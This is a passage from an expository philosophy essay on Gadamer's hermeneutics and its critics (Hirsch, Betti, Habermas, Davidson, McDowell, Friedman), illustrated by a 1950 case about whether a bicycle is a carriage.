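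A court case can illustrate Gadamer's account, though he does not discuss it himself. The Licensing Act of 1872 made it an offence in England to be drunk in a public place while in charge of "any carriage, horse, cattle, or steam engine". In January 1950 the police arrested a drunk man who was pushing a bicycle through Ilfracombe, in Devon. The magistrates convicted him, he appealed, and the High Court had to decide whether a bicycle is a carriage.

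### Two people and what they talk about

The German word for understanding, *Verstehen*, is close to *Verständigung*, which means coming to an understanding, and to *Einverständnis*, which means agreement. In keeping with these links, Gadamer holds that understanding always involves two partners and a subject matter (*Sache*) on which they are trying to agree. If two neighbours discuss whether a footbridge is safe, each thinks about the bridge and treats what the other says as a claim about it. If one then says that it must be safe because he dreamed about it, the other will probably stop thinking about the bridge and start thinking about him. Gadamer says that we then ask, "how did he come to such an opinion?" He regards this question as a detour that people take when they can no longer find a shared meaning.

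Gadamer finds the same pattern in Spinoza's seventeenth-century advice on reading the Bible. Readers can follow Euclid's geometry without studying his life and habits, because they can see for themselves whether a proof works. But a reader who cannot see how a miracle story could be true has to investigate the author and his times to find out what he had in mind.

### Why the reader does not enter the author's mind

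Friedrich Schleiermacher, a German theologian of the early nineteenth century, turned hermeneutics into a general theory of understanding. According to Gadamer, he also made Spinoza's exception into the rule. Schleiermacher thought that people misunderstand one another as a matter of course, so an interpreter needs a method from the start. The method has a grammatical part and a psychological part, which aims to re-create the process by which the author produced the work. This psychological part ends in "divination", in which the interpreter grasps the author's individuality directly by transforming himself, as it were, into the author. Schleiermacher believed this was possible because everyone carries a little of everyone else within him.

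An interpreter who succeeded in this would understand the author better than the author did. Gadamer thinks this is true in a limited sense. Someone learning a foreign language has to learn explicitly the grammatical rules that native writers follow without noticing. But knowing those rules does not give the learner more knowledge than the writer has of the subject being discussed.

Gadamer's main objection is that Schleiermacher's interpreter never asks whether what the author says is true, and reads a treatise on justice as he would read a poem, as the expression of a life. Gadamer agrees that we should put ourselves in the author's position, but he takes this to mean trying to see how what the author says could be right, even strengthening the arguments if we can. The judges in the bicycle case needed to know what the Act prohibited, not what its drafter was thinking.

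Gadamer also argues that the meaning of a text always goes beyond its author, because later readers bring questions the author never considered. He concludes that "we understand in a different way, if we understand at all". This is plausible for laws, which legislators write to cover cases they cannot foresee, but less so for a note asking someone to buy milk, since a person who grasps what the writer wanted has understood the whole note. Gadamer allows that we can ask what an author had in mind, but regards this as a separate, more limited task.

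### Prejudice and the hermeneutic circle

As soon as the first words of a text make some sense, a reader projects a meaning for the whole, based on what he expects, and revises it as he reads on. His idea of the whole and the meaning he gives to each part depend on each other, which is called the hermeneutic circle.

Someone who reads the word "carriage" in an Act of 1872 will probably picture a horse-drawn vehicle. The next word in the list, "horse", seems to confirm this. But the list continues with cattle and steam engines, so he has to think again. These now look like things that could hurt people if a drunk person were in charge of them. If that is what the list is for, "carriage" may cover more than he first pictured.

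Gadamer says that we usually discover our mistaken expectations when we are "pulled up short" by a text that makes no sense to us or conflicts with what we expected. A reader can ignore one such difficulty, but he cannot go on misunderstanding a word forever, because the mistake will affect his reading of everything around it. Schoolchildren learn this from Latin, where a pupil who has taken the wrong noun as the subject of a sentence may not notice until he reaches a verb that does not fit.

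The reader's first idea of the whole only has to be definite enough for him to see where it fails. If it had to be correct, the hermeneutic circle would be vicious. The philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller criticised talk of such a circle on logical grounds, and Gadamer replied that he had never meant it as a form of proof.

Ancient teachers of rhetoric knew that parts and wholes depend on each other, and Schleiermacher applied the idea to the author's life as well as to the text. As Gadamer describes him, he thought the circular movement between part and whole ends when the reader understands the text perfectly. Gadamer's teacher Martin Heidegger argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that interpreters always bring something of their own with them. They should work out their expectations from "the things themselves" and not rely on fancies and popular ideas. An interpreter can replace one expectation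 with a better one but always has some, so the circle does not end. Heidegger made this point to investigate what it is for anything to be, and Gadamer took it over to ask what follows for history, law and the study of literature. Gadamer offers it as a description of what every good interpreter already does, not as a new method.

Gadamer calls the interpreter's expectations prejudices. In German legal language a "prejudice" (*Vorurteil*) was a provisional verdict that a court gave before its final one, and it could turn out to be right. Gadamer blames the writers of the Enlightenment for using the word only for unfounded judgements. They wanted to get rid of all prejudices, and Gadamer replies that this demand is itself a prejudice, "the prejudice against prejudice". He points to René Descartes, who set out to rebuild human knowledge from the beginning but kept to a provisional morality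 in the meantime, because he could not suspend his ideas about how to behave until he had finished.

Enlightenment writers traced prejudices to haste and respect for authority. Gadamer agrees that authority misleads people who let it replace their own judgement. But he argues that we properly grant authority to people because we recognise that they know more than we do, as a patient does with a doctor, and that we could in principle find out that what they tell us is true. He defends tradition in a similar way. A tradition lasts only if people keep taking it up, which he calls an inconspicuous act of reason.

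That description of authority and tradition is too generous. People also obey out of fear, and some customs last because the people they harm lack the power to end them. But Gadamer's account of understanding requires only that some inherited judgements are true, and that nobody can examine all of their own judgements at once.

People do not usually notice a prejudice while relying on it. A judge who had never had to deal with a bicycle might not realise that he thought of carriages as things that horses pull. Gadamer says that a prejudice becomes visible when something provokes it, often a text that conflicts with it. In his view, the reader should then treat the prejudice as a question and put it at risk, neither clinging to it nor simply adopting what the text says. Gadamer also tries to explain the harder matter of how readers can tell true prejudices from false ones.

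### Effective history and horizons

Courts had considered bicycles before the judges of 1950 did. In 1879 a court upheld a cyclist's conviction under a law against driving carriages furiously. The following year another court decided that a cyclist did not have to pay a turnpike toll on carriages. These decisions helped shape the law as it stood for anyone who took up the question later.

Gadamer calls this continuing influence *effective history* (*Wirkungsgeschichte*). The effects of a text, including earlier interpretations of it, influence what later readers find worth asking about, even if those readers have never heard of the interpretations. People who have never opened Plato, for example, may have learned at school to distinguish knowledge from opinion. Gadamer thinks that historians who rely on their critical methods to keep them neutral are especially likely to overlook this influence.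 We can become more aware of how history has affected us, but never fully aware, because we cannot view our own situation from outside.

A person's horizon is everything he can see from his situation. Gadamer took the term from Nietzsche and Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. He uses it partly because a horizon lets us see beyond what is close to us and judge what is close in proportion. Someone with a narrow horizon overrates whatever is nearest.

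Gadamer thinks that to understand an Act of 1872, we have to try to find out how things looked to people at the time, since otherwise we will read our own expectations into what they wrote. But he doesn't think we leave our own horizon and enter the Victorian one, as if the two were closed off from each other. We have to bring ourselves into the other person's situation, because without questions of our own we would have no way of exploring it. Horizons also move with the people who have them. The roads, courts and vehicles of 1872 changed gradually into those of 1950, and the judges' own idea of a carriage came out of that history.

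Gadamer also thinks it is a mistake to stop once we have found out how things looked to somebody else. A doctor may learn about a patient's condition by letting him talk, and an examiner may ask a student questions that the examiner can already answer. Both come to understand what the other person thinks, but they aren't trying to reach agreement on the subject or putting their own opinions at risk. A historian can read old texts in this way too. Gadamer objects that such a historian has given up the idea that he might learn something true from them.

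When understanding goes further than this, there is a *fusion of horizons*. The reader works out what the text meant in its own time and, in the same process, relates it to the present, so that he comes to see the subject in a new way. In the bicycle case, the judges had to connect a law written for streets full of horses with a man who had probably never driven a horse. They decided that a bicycle is a carriage for the purposes of the Act, which protects the public from drunken people. Few of the legislators of 1872 are likely to have thought about bicycles, which were still a novelty, and the judges did not have the answer in mind before they considered the Act and the case together.

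Gadamer himself raises the objection that if no horizon is ever closed, it may be misleading to speak of several horizons fusing. He answers that a careful reader has to bring out the tension between the past and the present before overcoming it. People who assume that their ancestors thought as they do also combine old and new, but without knowing it.

Gadamer concludes that applying a text to one's own situation is part of understanding it, not a further step taken afterwards. His model is law. A judge has to know a law's original meaning and take account of how circumstances have changed, but he does not have to follow what its makers said in parliament about their intentions. Nor may he decide as he likes, because the law binds him as it binds everyone else. Gadamer adds that under an absolute ruler who can explain his commands however he wishes, there is nothing left to interpret.

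The Italian legal scholar Emilio Betti held that this is true of judges but not of historians of law, who want to know only what a law meant and what historical importance it had. Gadamer replied that a historian also begins with a present-day sense of the words and has to distinguish it from what they meant at the time. This shows that historians need to be aware of their own assumptions. It is less clear that it shows, as Gadamer wants, that the present contributes to the meaning they find. A historian who asks whether people in 1872 called bicycles carriages may notice his modern assumption in order to set it aside.

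### Questions and answers

Gadamer says that we understand a text only when we understand the question it answers. The laws in the two earlier decisions about bicycles answer different questions, which is why one court could treat a bicycle as a carriage and the other could refuse to without the contradiction there seems to be. The first law was about dangerous driving, and a fast bicycle can knock somebody down. The other was about who should pay for using a road, and a bicycle does far less damage to a road than a loaded wagon.

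He learned this partly from Plato's dialogues, in which people tired of Socrates' questions try asking their own and find it harder than answering. To ask a real question, a person must know he does not know something. A real question also has limits. It leaves open whether a thing is this or that while taking other things for granted, and if these are false, the question has no good answer. There is no method for thinking of good questions. Gadamer admires Socrates for looking for the strength in what other people say, where a debater would look for weak points.

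The English philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood had already proposed a "logic of question and answer". In one of his examples, we can work out Nelson's plan for the Battle of Trafalgar from the course of the battle because the plan succeeded, but we cannot work out the losing side's plan this way. Gadamer objects that events rarely go according to plan. He prefers Tolstoy's account of General Kutuzov, who sleeps through a council of war while the strategists calculate every possibility, and then spends the night before the battle visiting the sentries. Similarly, an author may have set out to answer one question and written a text that answers another. Gadamer thinks the reader is normally looking for the question that the text does answer.

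Gadamer also holds that to understand a question is to ask it. A reader who works out what problem a text was meant to solve will think about that problem himself, so the old question merges with his own. This is another way to describe the fusion of horizons. The judges in 1950 could hardly consider what the Act was meant to prevent without considering what it should prevent on the streets of Ilfracombe.

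Gadamer accepts that there are questions we no longer ask. We know why people once asked how to build a perpetual motion machine, but we have stopped asking because we know it is impossible. He says that we understand such questions only in an "inauthentic" sense. But there are a great many of them, including most of those that astrologers and alchemists asked, and historians understand them well. If only questions we still ask count as properly understood, Gadamer's claim is true by definition. It is more convincing as an account of reading Plato on justice, because we still ask his question.

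### Expecting a text to be true

Gadamer says that when we read something, we assume that it forms a coherent whole and that what it says is "the complete truth". He calls this assumption the fore-conception of completeness. In his example, a friend writes to you with news from abroad. You believe the news because your friend was there and you were not, rather than treating the letter as evidence of your friend's peculiar opinions. Gadamer thinks we should approach old texts the same way, open to the possibility that the author knew more about the subject than we do.

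Some writing does not seem to fit this account, such as a novel that gives real people false names or a book whose author is hiding his opinions from a censor. Gadamer discusses these cases in a note and compares them with irony. When a friend looks out at a downpour and says "Lovely weather", you realise she is being ironic because you both know the weather is awful. Gadamer argues that even here, understanding depends on agreement about the subject. In a later addition to the note, he refers to Davidson's collected essays and says that philosophers had been discussing such problems on "too narrowly semantic a basis".

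The philosopher Bjørn Ramberg compared Gadamer's fore-conception of completeness with Davidson's principle of charity in *Illuminating Language* (2003). Midtgarden (2026) sets out and develops Ramberg's argument in *Ramberg's hermeneutical reading of Davidson and Rorty*. Gadamer's principle, like Davidson's, has one part about coherence and another about truth.

For both Gadamer and Davidson, we expect what others say to be true, and this expectation guides how we interpret their words. Suppose your friend's letter says, "The bank has burst and the whole street is under water." You take "bank" to mean the side of a river because the sentence could easily be true of a riverbank but not of a financial institution. So you rely on the expectation of truth in settling what the words mean, not only afterwards in deciding whether to believe them. Similarly, Davidson's interpreter takes "Es regnet"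 to be about rain because Kurt accepts the sentence when it is raining.

Unlike Davidson's charity, Gadamer's expectation can fail. In the Book of Joshua, the sun stands still for about a day while the Israelites win a battle. A reader who cannot believe this may stop asking whether the story is true and ask instead how anyone came to believe it. Perhaps the writer thought that the sun travels round the earth, so that God had only to make it pause. The reader is then studying the author's opinions and no longer trying to agree with him. Davidson's interpreter may also decide that a particular sentence is false, but she cannot give up charity as a whole.

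The two principles are compatible because Gadamer's concerns what a particular text says, while Davidson's concerns a speaker's beliefs as a whole. Gadamer's expectation can fail in the case of Joshua only because Davidson's assumption holds. We can say that the writer was wrong about the *sun* only because he was right about so much else, for example that it rises and sets and gives light.

Gadamer and Davidson also differ over whether interpreters should expect to learn from others. Davidson's interpreter may change her mind if a speaker turns out to know better, but the principle of charity does not require her to look for such cases. Gadamer's reader expects them and should be open to what others say, which includes accepting some things that count against him even when nobody forces him to. The philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff, whom Midtgarden quotes, prefers Gadamer's account because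 she thinks its demand for openness does more than charity to keep our own beliefs open to revision. Her point about emphasis is fair, but openness alone would not help an interpreter who does not yet know what the speaker is saying, because she would have nothing definite to be open to.

Gadamer also describes the experience of understanding. He compares reading a text to dealing with another person, although he admits that a text, unlike a person, speaks only when readers make it speak. He distinguishes three attitudes we can take towards other people. We can study their behaviour in order to predict it. We can recognise them as individuals but claim to understand them better than they understand themselves, as teachers and welfare workers sometimes do. Or we can listen to what they say as something that might be true and might concern us. Gadamer thinks only someone with the third attitude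 is really open to another person or to a text. Ramberg, as quoted by Midtgarden, says the experience of truth that interests Gadamer is "communicative" and available only to people who take part in a dialogue.

Davidson's interpreter might seem to take the first of these attitudes, since she notes which sentences Kurt accepts and predicts which he will accept next. But Davidson was stating a condition that any correct theory of a speaker's meaning has to meet, whatever the interpreter feels about the speaker, rather than recommending an attitude towards other people. At least in his original account, she could arrive at such a theory by watching Kurt and his neighbours from a window for long enough, without considering whether Kurt might know something about the weather that she does not.

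## If several interpretations are possible, can any be right or wrong?

Gadamer holds that we understand differently if we understand at all, and Davidson accepts that several theories of what a speaker means can fit all the evidence. This raises a worry about relativism about meaning, even for those who reject relativism about the world. Everyone might agree that whether witchcraft causes misfortune does not depend on who is asking, yet there might still be no correct answer to what the Azande mean when they say that it does. Bourke (1996), in *One Dogma and One Innocuous Truth of Relativism*, separates these problems. Bourke thinks Gadamer can answer those who say that different languages confine their speakers to different worlds, but that he leaves the indeterminacy of meaning untouched.

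Several interpretations can be right without every interpretation being right. If someone asks you to name a European capital, "Lisbon" and "Vienna" are both correct and "Chicago" is not. A relativist about interpretation goes further and says that a reading is only ever right for a particular reader or community. Gadamer did not believe this. Drechsler's (1998) review of the Library of Living Philosophers volume *The Philosophy of Hans-Georg Gadamer* quotes a reply in which Gadamer says that there are "simply false interpretations". His critics thought his account gave him no way to tell which interpretations are false.

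### The author's meaning

E. D. Hirsch, an American professor of English, attacked Gadamer in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967). He argued that an interpretation can be correct only if it matches something that stays the same as readers change. The words alone cannot be that standard, because they can have several meanings. Hirsch concluded that only the author's meaning can serve. If critics discard it, he thought, each will find a different meaning and nobody can say whose is valid.

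Later readers find new things in old texts, and Hirsch explains this by distinguishing meaning from significance. The *meaning* of a text is what its author expressed by the words. Its *significance* is the relation between that meaning and something else, such as another period or set of values. Suppose a soldier writes home in October 1914 that he expects to be back by Christmas. His letter means the same to his mother and to a historian a century later, but it has a different significance for the historian, who knows how long the war lasted. On Hirsch's view, Gadamer mistakes changes in significance for changes in meaning.

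Hirsch (1976), in *The Aims of Interpretation*, defends the distinction by appealing to ordinary experience. We recognise the inkwell we saw yesterday even though we see it today in different circumstances, so we must be able to separate a thing from its context. He adds that a theorist who denied that interpretations can be correct once told him that he had not interpreted the theorist's writings correctly.

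Hirsch also objected to the fusion of horizons. Readers cannot combine the text's point of view with their own unless they have already grasped it, and in that case they understood the text before any fusion took place. The American philosopher Stanley Rosen made a similar point in 1997, that we have to understand something before we can interpret it. Drechsler reports Gadamer's reply that the reverse is also convincing, since we interpret a text in order to understand what we could not understand before. This describes fairly how people read, but it leaves Hirsch's question open. The historian may need many modern ideas to work out what the soldier wrote, and the soldier's meaning may still be what she is trying to find.

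Gadamer's better reply is that if the artist's own understanding of the work were the standard, the artist would have to tell us what he meant but failed to bring out in it. Hirsch's argument about recognition does not refute this, because it shows that a text's meaning can stay the same, but not that the author fixes it. Judges deciding in 1950 whether a bicycle was a "carriage" could look for a stable meaning in how people used the word in 1872, without asking what the drafter was thinking. Whether the standard is common usage or the drafter's thoughts, anyone who took "cattle" to cover bicycles would be wrong.

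Hirsch partly concedes this in his later book. He says that the author's intention is not the only possible norm, and that choosing it is an ethical decision that the nature of texts does not require. He still defends it as the only practical norm for a discipline that aims at knowledge.

The bicycle also shows how hard it can be to separate meaning from significance. Hirsch can say that the legislators had a *type* of thing in mind that includes vehicles they never thought of, but somebody has to decide what the type was. It might have been vehicles drawn by animals, or vehicles that are dangerous when a drunk person is in charge of them. The judges settled this partly by considering what the law was for, so they had to apply the Act to find out what it meant. Gadamer's theory fits this case better than Hirsch's, though Hirsch's fits the soldier's letter better.

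### Betti's canons

Emilio Betti, who had drawn a similar distinction before Hirsch, proposed four canons for interpreters. The interpreter must judge a text by its own standards, not by what he would like it to say. He must understand the parts through the whole and the whole through the parts. He must also rethink the author's thought within his own experience, and bring his own mind into harmony with the author's. Betti complained that Gadamer's theory could at best ensure that an interpretation was coherent, not that it was correct.

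Gadamer replied that he was "describing what is the case", not proposing a method. He thought a rule against false prejudices would be useless, because interpreters cannot separate their helpful prejudices from their harmful ones before they start. But he does give a criterion of correct understanding, that all the details harmonise with the whole. This rules out many readings, such as one that takes an Act mentioning steam engines to be only about transport by horse.

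Betti is nevertheless right that coherence is not enough. A detective may be able to fit every clue into a story in which the butler is guilty, and also into one in which the cook is. Gadamer's criterion would rule out a story that failed to explain a clue, but it gives no way to choose between two stories that explain them all.

### Distance in time

In the first edition of *Truth and Method*, Gadamer said that only temporal distance could separate the prejudices that help us to understand from those that mislead us. He gave the example of critics, who are notoriously unsure about the art of their contemporaries because they share many of the artists' assumptions without noticing them. As a work's connections with the present fade, assumptions that only one generation held lose their influence, and the work's real content becomes easier to see.

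Gadamer disagrees with the many historians who had concluded from experiences like this that we can know an event objectively only once it is of purely historical interest. Time filters out some errors, but it also brings new sources of understanding, because later readers see connections that nobody could have seen before. He thinks this process never ends, so no interpretation is ever final.

Gadamer later decided that he had overstated the role of time. In the 1986 edition he changed "only" to "often" and explained in a note that other kinds of distance could have the same effect. A foreigner may notice what everyone in a village takes for granted, and a friend who disagrees with you may notice your own assumptions.

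A famous forgery shows why he needed to make this change. The Donation of Constantine was a document in which the emperor Constantine supposedly gave the pope authority over the western Roman Empire. Somebody forged it in the eighth century, and few people questioned it for some six hundred years, although each generation of readers was further from Constantine than the last. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla exposed it by pointing out that its Latin was not that of Constantine's time and that it included "satraps", a title for Persian governors, among the officials of Rome. Valla was working for a king who was in conflict with the pope.

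Valla's distance from the papal court gave him a motive for looking closely, but it did not prove anything, since it could just as easily have led him to condemn a genuine document. His reasons for calling the Donation a forgery were its Latin and the satraps. Distance therefore helps to explain how errors come to light, but an interpreter cannot use it as a test. She cannot find out which of her own prejudices are false by checking how old the text is. She has to look for details that do not fit, as Valla did and as Betti's first two canons require.

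### A tradition that deceives its members

Gadamer assumes that a false prejudice will eventually meet something that challenges it. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas questioned this in 1967. He agreed that nobody reasons from outside all traditions, but he thought Gadamer described tradition as though it were only a conversation, when it also helps some people keep power over others. Servants may agree that their masters deserve obedience because for generations anyone who said otherwise was punished. This agreement then shapes the words masters and servants use to discuss the matter. An interpreter who listens openly to such a tradition may adopt its distortions.

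Habermas modelled his remedy on psychoanalysis. The analyst explains what a patient says by causes the patient cannot see, and Habermas wanted a theory that could do the same for a society. To recognise false agreement, he proposed comparing actual agreements with those people would reach in a discussion free from force.

Gadamer answered that power and economic interest are within the reach of language, since people can come to understand and discuss them. He also disliked the comparison between social criticism and medicine, because patients ask for treatment and nobody has appointed the critic as doctor to his fellow citizens. A critic who treats every opposing argument as a symptom has stopped discussing the subject. Gadamer later recalled, in a passage that Drechsler quotes, that Habermas had wanted *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, to become a science. Gadamer had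 replied that science should be subordinate to practical wisdom.

Habermas is right that a conversation may never expose a prejudice that all its participants share, particularly if some of them benefit from it. This does not show that people need a theory outside a tradition to criticise it. Wachterhauser (2002), in *Getting it Right*, points out that communities often revise a norm to serve its purpose better. Campaigners for women's suffrage, for example, could appeal to the principle that government requires the consent of the governed, which many of their opponents already accepted. Their argument came from within the tradition, although people whom the tradition had excluded had to press it.

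### Different numbers for the same temperature

Hirsch and Betti assume there is one correct meaning for interpreters to find. Davidson thought that even complete evidence would not single out one meaning, and that this did not matter.

Suppose that Kurt's interpreter knows every sentence he has ever held true and the circumstances in which he did so. Several theories of what he means and believes might fit all of this evidence. Rawling compares this with science, where different theories can account for the same observations, perhaps even for every observation that humans could make. In science we may still think that one of the theories is true, even though we cannot find out which. But Davidson holds that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about Kurt's meaning is all there is to learn, so if two theories fit all of that equally well, no hidden fact makes one right and the other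 wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, there will always be such rivals, and no objective criterion can decide between them.

Davidson compared the rival theories with scales of temperature:

| | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 50 |
| Tuesday | 20 | 68 |
| Wednesday | 25 | 77 |

The numbers in the two columns are different, but they record the same facts. Both show that each day was warmer than the one before, and that the second rise was half as large as the first (5 against 10 in Celsius, 9 against 18 in Fahrenheit). Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts the Celsius column to the Fahrenheit one. Some apparent facts depend on the scale. Twenty is twice ten, but 68 is not twice 50, so it means nothing to say that Tuesday was twice as hot as Monday.

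Davidson gives a similar example about preferences. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent how much a person values three things, then −17, −2 and 13 represent it just as well, because the middle number is still halfway between the others. He thinks an interpreter uses her own sentences as we use numbers, to keep track of the relations among Kurt's thoughts and between those thoughts and the world. Two interpreters can use different sentences to track the same relations, but they can also get them wrong, just as a column that made Monday the warmest day would be wrong on either scale.

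The comparison works best for Davidson's example about the reference of words. The example assumes that everything has exactly one shadow. On one theory, the name "Wilt" refers to a certain man, and "is tall" applies to tall things. On another, "Wilt" refers to the man's shadow, and "is tall" applies to the shadows of tall things. The second theory sounds absurd, but by its rules "Wilt is tall" is true if and only if Wilt's shadow is the shadow of something tall, which is so if and only if Wilt is tall. The theories therefore differ about both parts of the sentence but not about when the whole sentence is true.

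### When two theories assign different beliefs

Davidson's comparison with temperature scales is harder to defend when the theories disagree about what the speaker believes. On one theory of what their word means, the islanders who class whales with herring and cod are mistaken, and on another they are right. These two theories seem to conflict, whereas 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature.

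Davidson could reply that whether the islanders are mistaken depends on how we describe them, just as whether one day is twice as hot as another depends on the temperature scale. On both theories they have the same information about how whales live. If nothing else about them bears on the question, there is no further fact about whether they are wrong. This is plausible. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. It would similarly be pointless to ask whether people who had called Pluto a planet before then held a false belief about it or only used the word more broadly.

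The reply does not work for your friend and the yawl. One description implies that he expects to find the shorter mast behind the rudder post, and the other implies that he expects it in front. Neither expectation can be converted into the other, so the two descriptions cannot both be true of him in the way that a day can be both 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. In practice, you can find out which is true by asking him to point to the mast.

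So the comparison with temperature scales covers only theories that divide the same expectations differently between meaning and belief. To cover all cases, Davidson needs the further claim that when two theories assign a speaker different expectations, the evidence always rules out at least one of them. This claim is reasonable, because a speaker's other remarks and actions keep narrowing the choice, but Davidson did not prove it. Ludwig's rival interpretations of "Es regnet", as being about rain or about drops of water in the air, would be a counterexample if nothing Kurt could say or do would distinguish them. Davidson would then have to deny that there was any fact about what Kurt expected to find, which is much harder to believe than that there are two scales of temperature.

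### Hoy's defence and Gadamer's answer

The American philosopher David Hoy defended Gadamer against Hirsch in an earlier book, and his 1997 essay "Post-Cartesian Interpretation" uses Davidson's arguments to do the same. The title refers to a picture of knowledge that goes back to Descartes, in which a mind is certain of its own contents and has to find out whether anything outside matches them. Hoy presents both Gadamer and Davidson as rejecting this picture.

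Davidson's views help Gadamer. If no speaker's meaning could be hidden from every possible interpreter, then an author has no private meaning that readers can never fully grasp. The indeterminacy of interpretation also shows how several readings can be right while others are wrong.

But Davidson also agrees with Hirsch in taking a speaker's intentions seriously. Your friend's "yawl" means "ketch" because that is how he uses it, whatever the dictionary says. Comparing indeterminacy to temperature scales supports the idea that there may be several right readings, but not Gadamer's view that a later reader can learn something from a text that earlier readers missed. A person who knows that it is 20 degrees Celsius learns nothing more about the weather from hearing that it is 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

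Drechsler used part of Gadamer's reply to Hoy as the motto of his review. In it, Gadamer writes that even the model sentence "snow is white" seems strange to him, and asks, "Who uttered this, even if it is true?" He says he is interested only in the precondition of communication, that one person really tries to understand what another thinks about something.

Davidson could answer that a T-sentence mentions a speaker and a time. But this would not meet Gadamer's objection, because he holds, as Lazurca explains, that the meaning of a statement is relative to the question it answers. "Snow is white" might answer a child who is learning the names of colours, or correct a painter who has made a snowfield blue. The T-sentence would be the same in both cases, so it would leave out the question being answered, which Gadamer thinks we have to understand.

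### Wachterhauser's realist reading

Brice Wachterhauser defends Gadamer against the charge of relativism without relying on Davidson. He thinks readers have wrongly equated Davidson's theory of knowledge with Gadamer's. He calls Gadamer "an uncompromising realist", meaning that Gadamer thinks we know the one world we all have in common.

Wachterhauser starts from Gadamer's claim that history and language shape our knowledge in ways we can never be fully aware of. It follows that we cannot be certain and any of our interpretations may be mistaken. But Wachterhauser points out that the possibility of being wrong does not imply that we cannot be right. If you see something in good light, and other people see it too, and it agrees with what you remember, you have enough reason to say that you know it is there. A standpoint limits what a person can see, but it is also necessary for seeing anything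 at all. On this account, an interpretation is true if it corresponds to the way things are.

Other readers think this makes Gadamer too much of a realist. *Is Gadamer a Realist?* (2019) accepts that he believes in one reality and many perspectives, but finds that Wachterhauser exaggerates how accessible that reality is. *Gadamer's Aspectival Realism* (Lynch 2021) raises a more serious problem. In Wachterhauser's account, each perspective reveals only part of reality, yet a thing is what it is because of its place in the whole, and no one can grasp the whole.

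Lynch compares this to the situation of a shipwrecked literary critic who has one legible sentence of *Moby-Dick* and an intact copy of *Pride and Prejudice*. The critic puts the sentence where it seems to fit best in Austen's novel and interprets it there. His interpretation may be profound, but it will not be what the sentence means in Melville's book. Lynch argues that if we always understand things in the wrong context, we always misunderstand them. He thinks Gadamer avoids the problem by denying that there is any complete view, even for an infinite mind. What we see from our own standpoint is then the thing itself as it shows itself on that occasion, rather than a fragment of something we are missing.

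Whichever of them is right about Gadamer, there is a further difficulty, because a person can be right about the subject of a text and wrong about the text. Taylor Carman, reviewing the *Cambridge Companion to Gadamer* (edited by Dostal and including Wachterhauser's essay), points out that Gadamer regularly distinguishes understanding a text from having theoretical knowledge of an object. Suppose a modern reader takes the Book of Joshua to say that the earth stopped turning. This reader's astronomy is better than the writer's, but the interpretation is wrong, because the writer says that the sun stood still. Realism about the world does not explain why it is wrong. For that we need evidence of how the writer and his contemporaries used their words, which is what Hirsch and Betti asked for.

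## Does reasoning from within a tradition give each tradition its own world?

On Wachterhauser's reading, Gadamer holds that we all know one common world, each from a different standpoint. The American philosopher Michael Friedman doubted that anyone who follows Gadamer on tradition is entitled to say this. If people learn from their tradition what counts as a reason, and traditions teach different things, it is unclear what makes the traditions views of the same world. Friedman raised this objection in his review of McDowell's *Mind and World*, which uses Gadamer to explain how human beings come to think at all.

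### How people come to have reasons

McDowell asked how our thinking can be answerable to the world. Davidson had said that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. On his view, rain acts on Kurt's eyes and skin and causes him to believe that it is raining, but what he sees and feels does not justify the belief. McDowell thinks this leaves our beliefs answerable only to one another.

The opposite view is that raw sensation justifies beliefs without concepts. McDowell follows the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars in calling this the Myth of the Given. A stab of pain can make you cry out, but a bare sensation does not present anything as being the case, so it cannot be evidence for anything. McDowell's solution is that human experience already involves concepts. Kurt looks out of the window and sees *that it is raining*. He can also think and say that it is raining, so what he sees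 can be his reason for believing it and for taking an umbrella.

Sellars used the phrase "space of reasons" for the network of relations of justification in which thinking takes place. A thermometer responds reliably to heat, but it is outside this network because it cannot justify its reading or ask whether the reading is right. Cats lack this ability too, so McDowell has to explain how human beings, who are also animals, acquire it.

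McDowell's answer is upbringing, which he calls *Bildung*. Children who learn a language also learn what supports what, for example that a wet pavement is evidence of rain, or that a promise is a reason to turn up. Panda quotes the passage in which McDowell calls a natural language a repository of tradition, a store of "historically accumulated wisdom" about what is a reason for what. Each generation can revise what it inherits, and McDowell adds that the inheritance includes a duty to examine it critically.

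This account is close to Gadamer's view of prejudice, and McDowell also takes from Gadamer a contrast between living in an environment and living in a world. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had described each animal's surroundings as consisting of the few things that matter to its life. One of his examples is a tick that sits on a twig until it smells a mammal, then drops. According to Gadamer, language gives people some distance from immediate pressures, so they can talk about how things are. A sheep on a hillside finds grass and avoids dogs. A shepherd also responds to his needs, but he can notice that the hill is limestone even if he has no use for the fact.

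### Many spaces, many worlds

Navigation shows how much traditions can differ about reasons, though none of these philosophers uses the example. In the 1960s, navigators on Puluwat, an atoll in the Caroline Islands of the western Pacific, still sailed without charts to islands far out of sight. An apprentice memorised the points on the horizon where certain stars rise and set. At sea he pictured the canoe as standing still while the islands moved past it. He judged how far he had come by picturing an island, out of sight to the side, moving backwards beneath one star's point after another. A sailor who grew up with charts pictures the islands as fixed and the boat as moving. The two sailors would give different reasons for thinking they are halfway there.

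Friedman objects that if people acquire the space of reasons along with a language and a tradition, there should be as many spaces of reasons as traditions. The Puluwat navigator and the sailor with the chart would each reason within a different one.

Friedman then turns to McDowell's claim that the conceptual is *unbounded*, meaning that whatever is the case can be thought, so no part of the world lies beyond the reach of concepts. Friedman asks whose concepts these are. If the world consists of what can be thought, and each tradition equips its members to think different things, then each space of reasons seems to be "constituting its own 'world'".

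Friedman's last point concerns the situation before a fusion of horizons, which can happen only once people from different traditions have met. Before the fusion, we do not yet have the stranger's concepts. McDowell cannot say that we and the stranger at least share a neutral reality, because he denies that any reality lies beyond the reach of concepts. There would just be two conceptual systems and two worlds, with nothing to connect them.

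Friedman's objection is better than the usual complaint that Gadamer is a relativist, because it uses McDowell's own premise against him. Most people believe in a single world because they think it exists whatever concepts anyone has. Friedman suspects that McDowell is no longer entitled to say this, and that the world he describes is constructed out of concepts, as idealists have often held.

### Looking from the side

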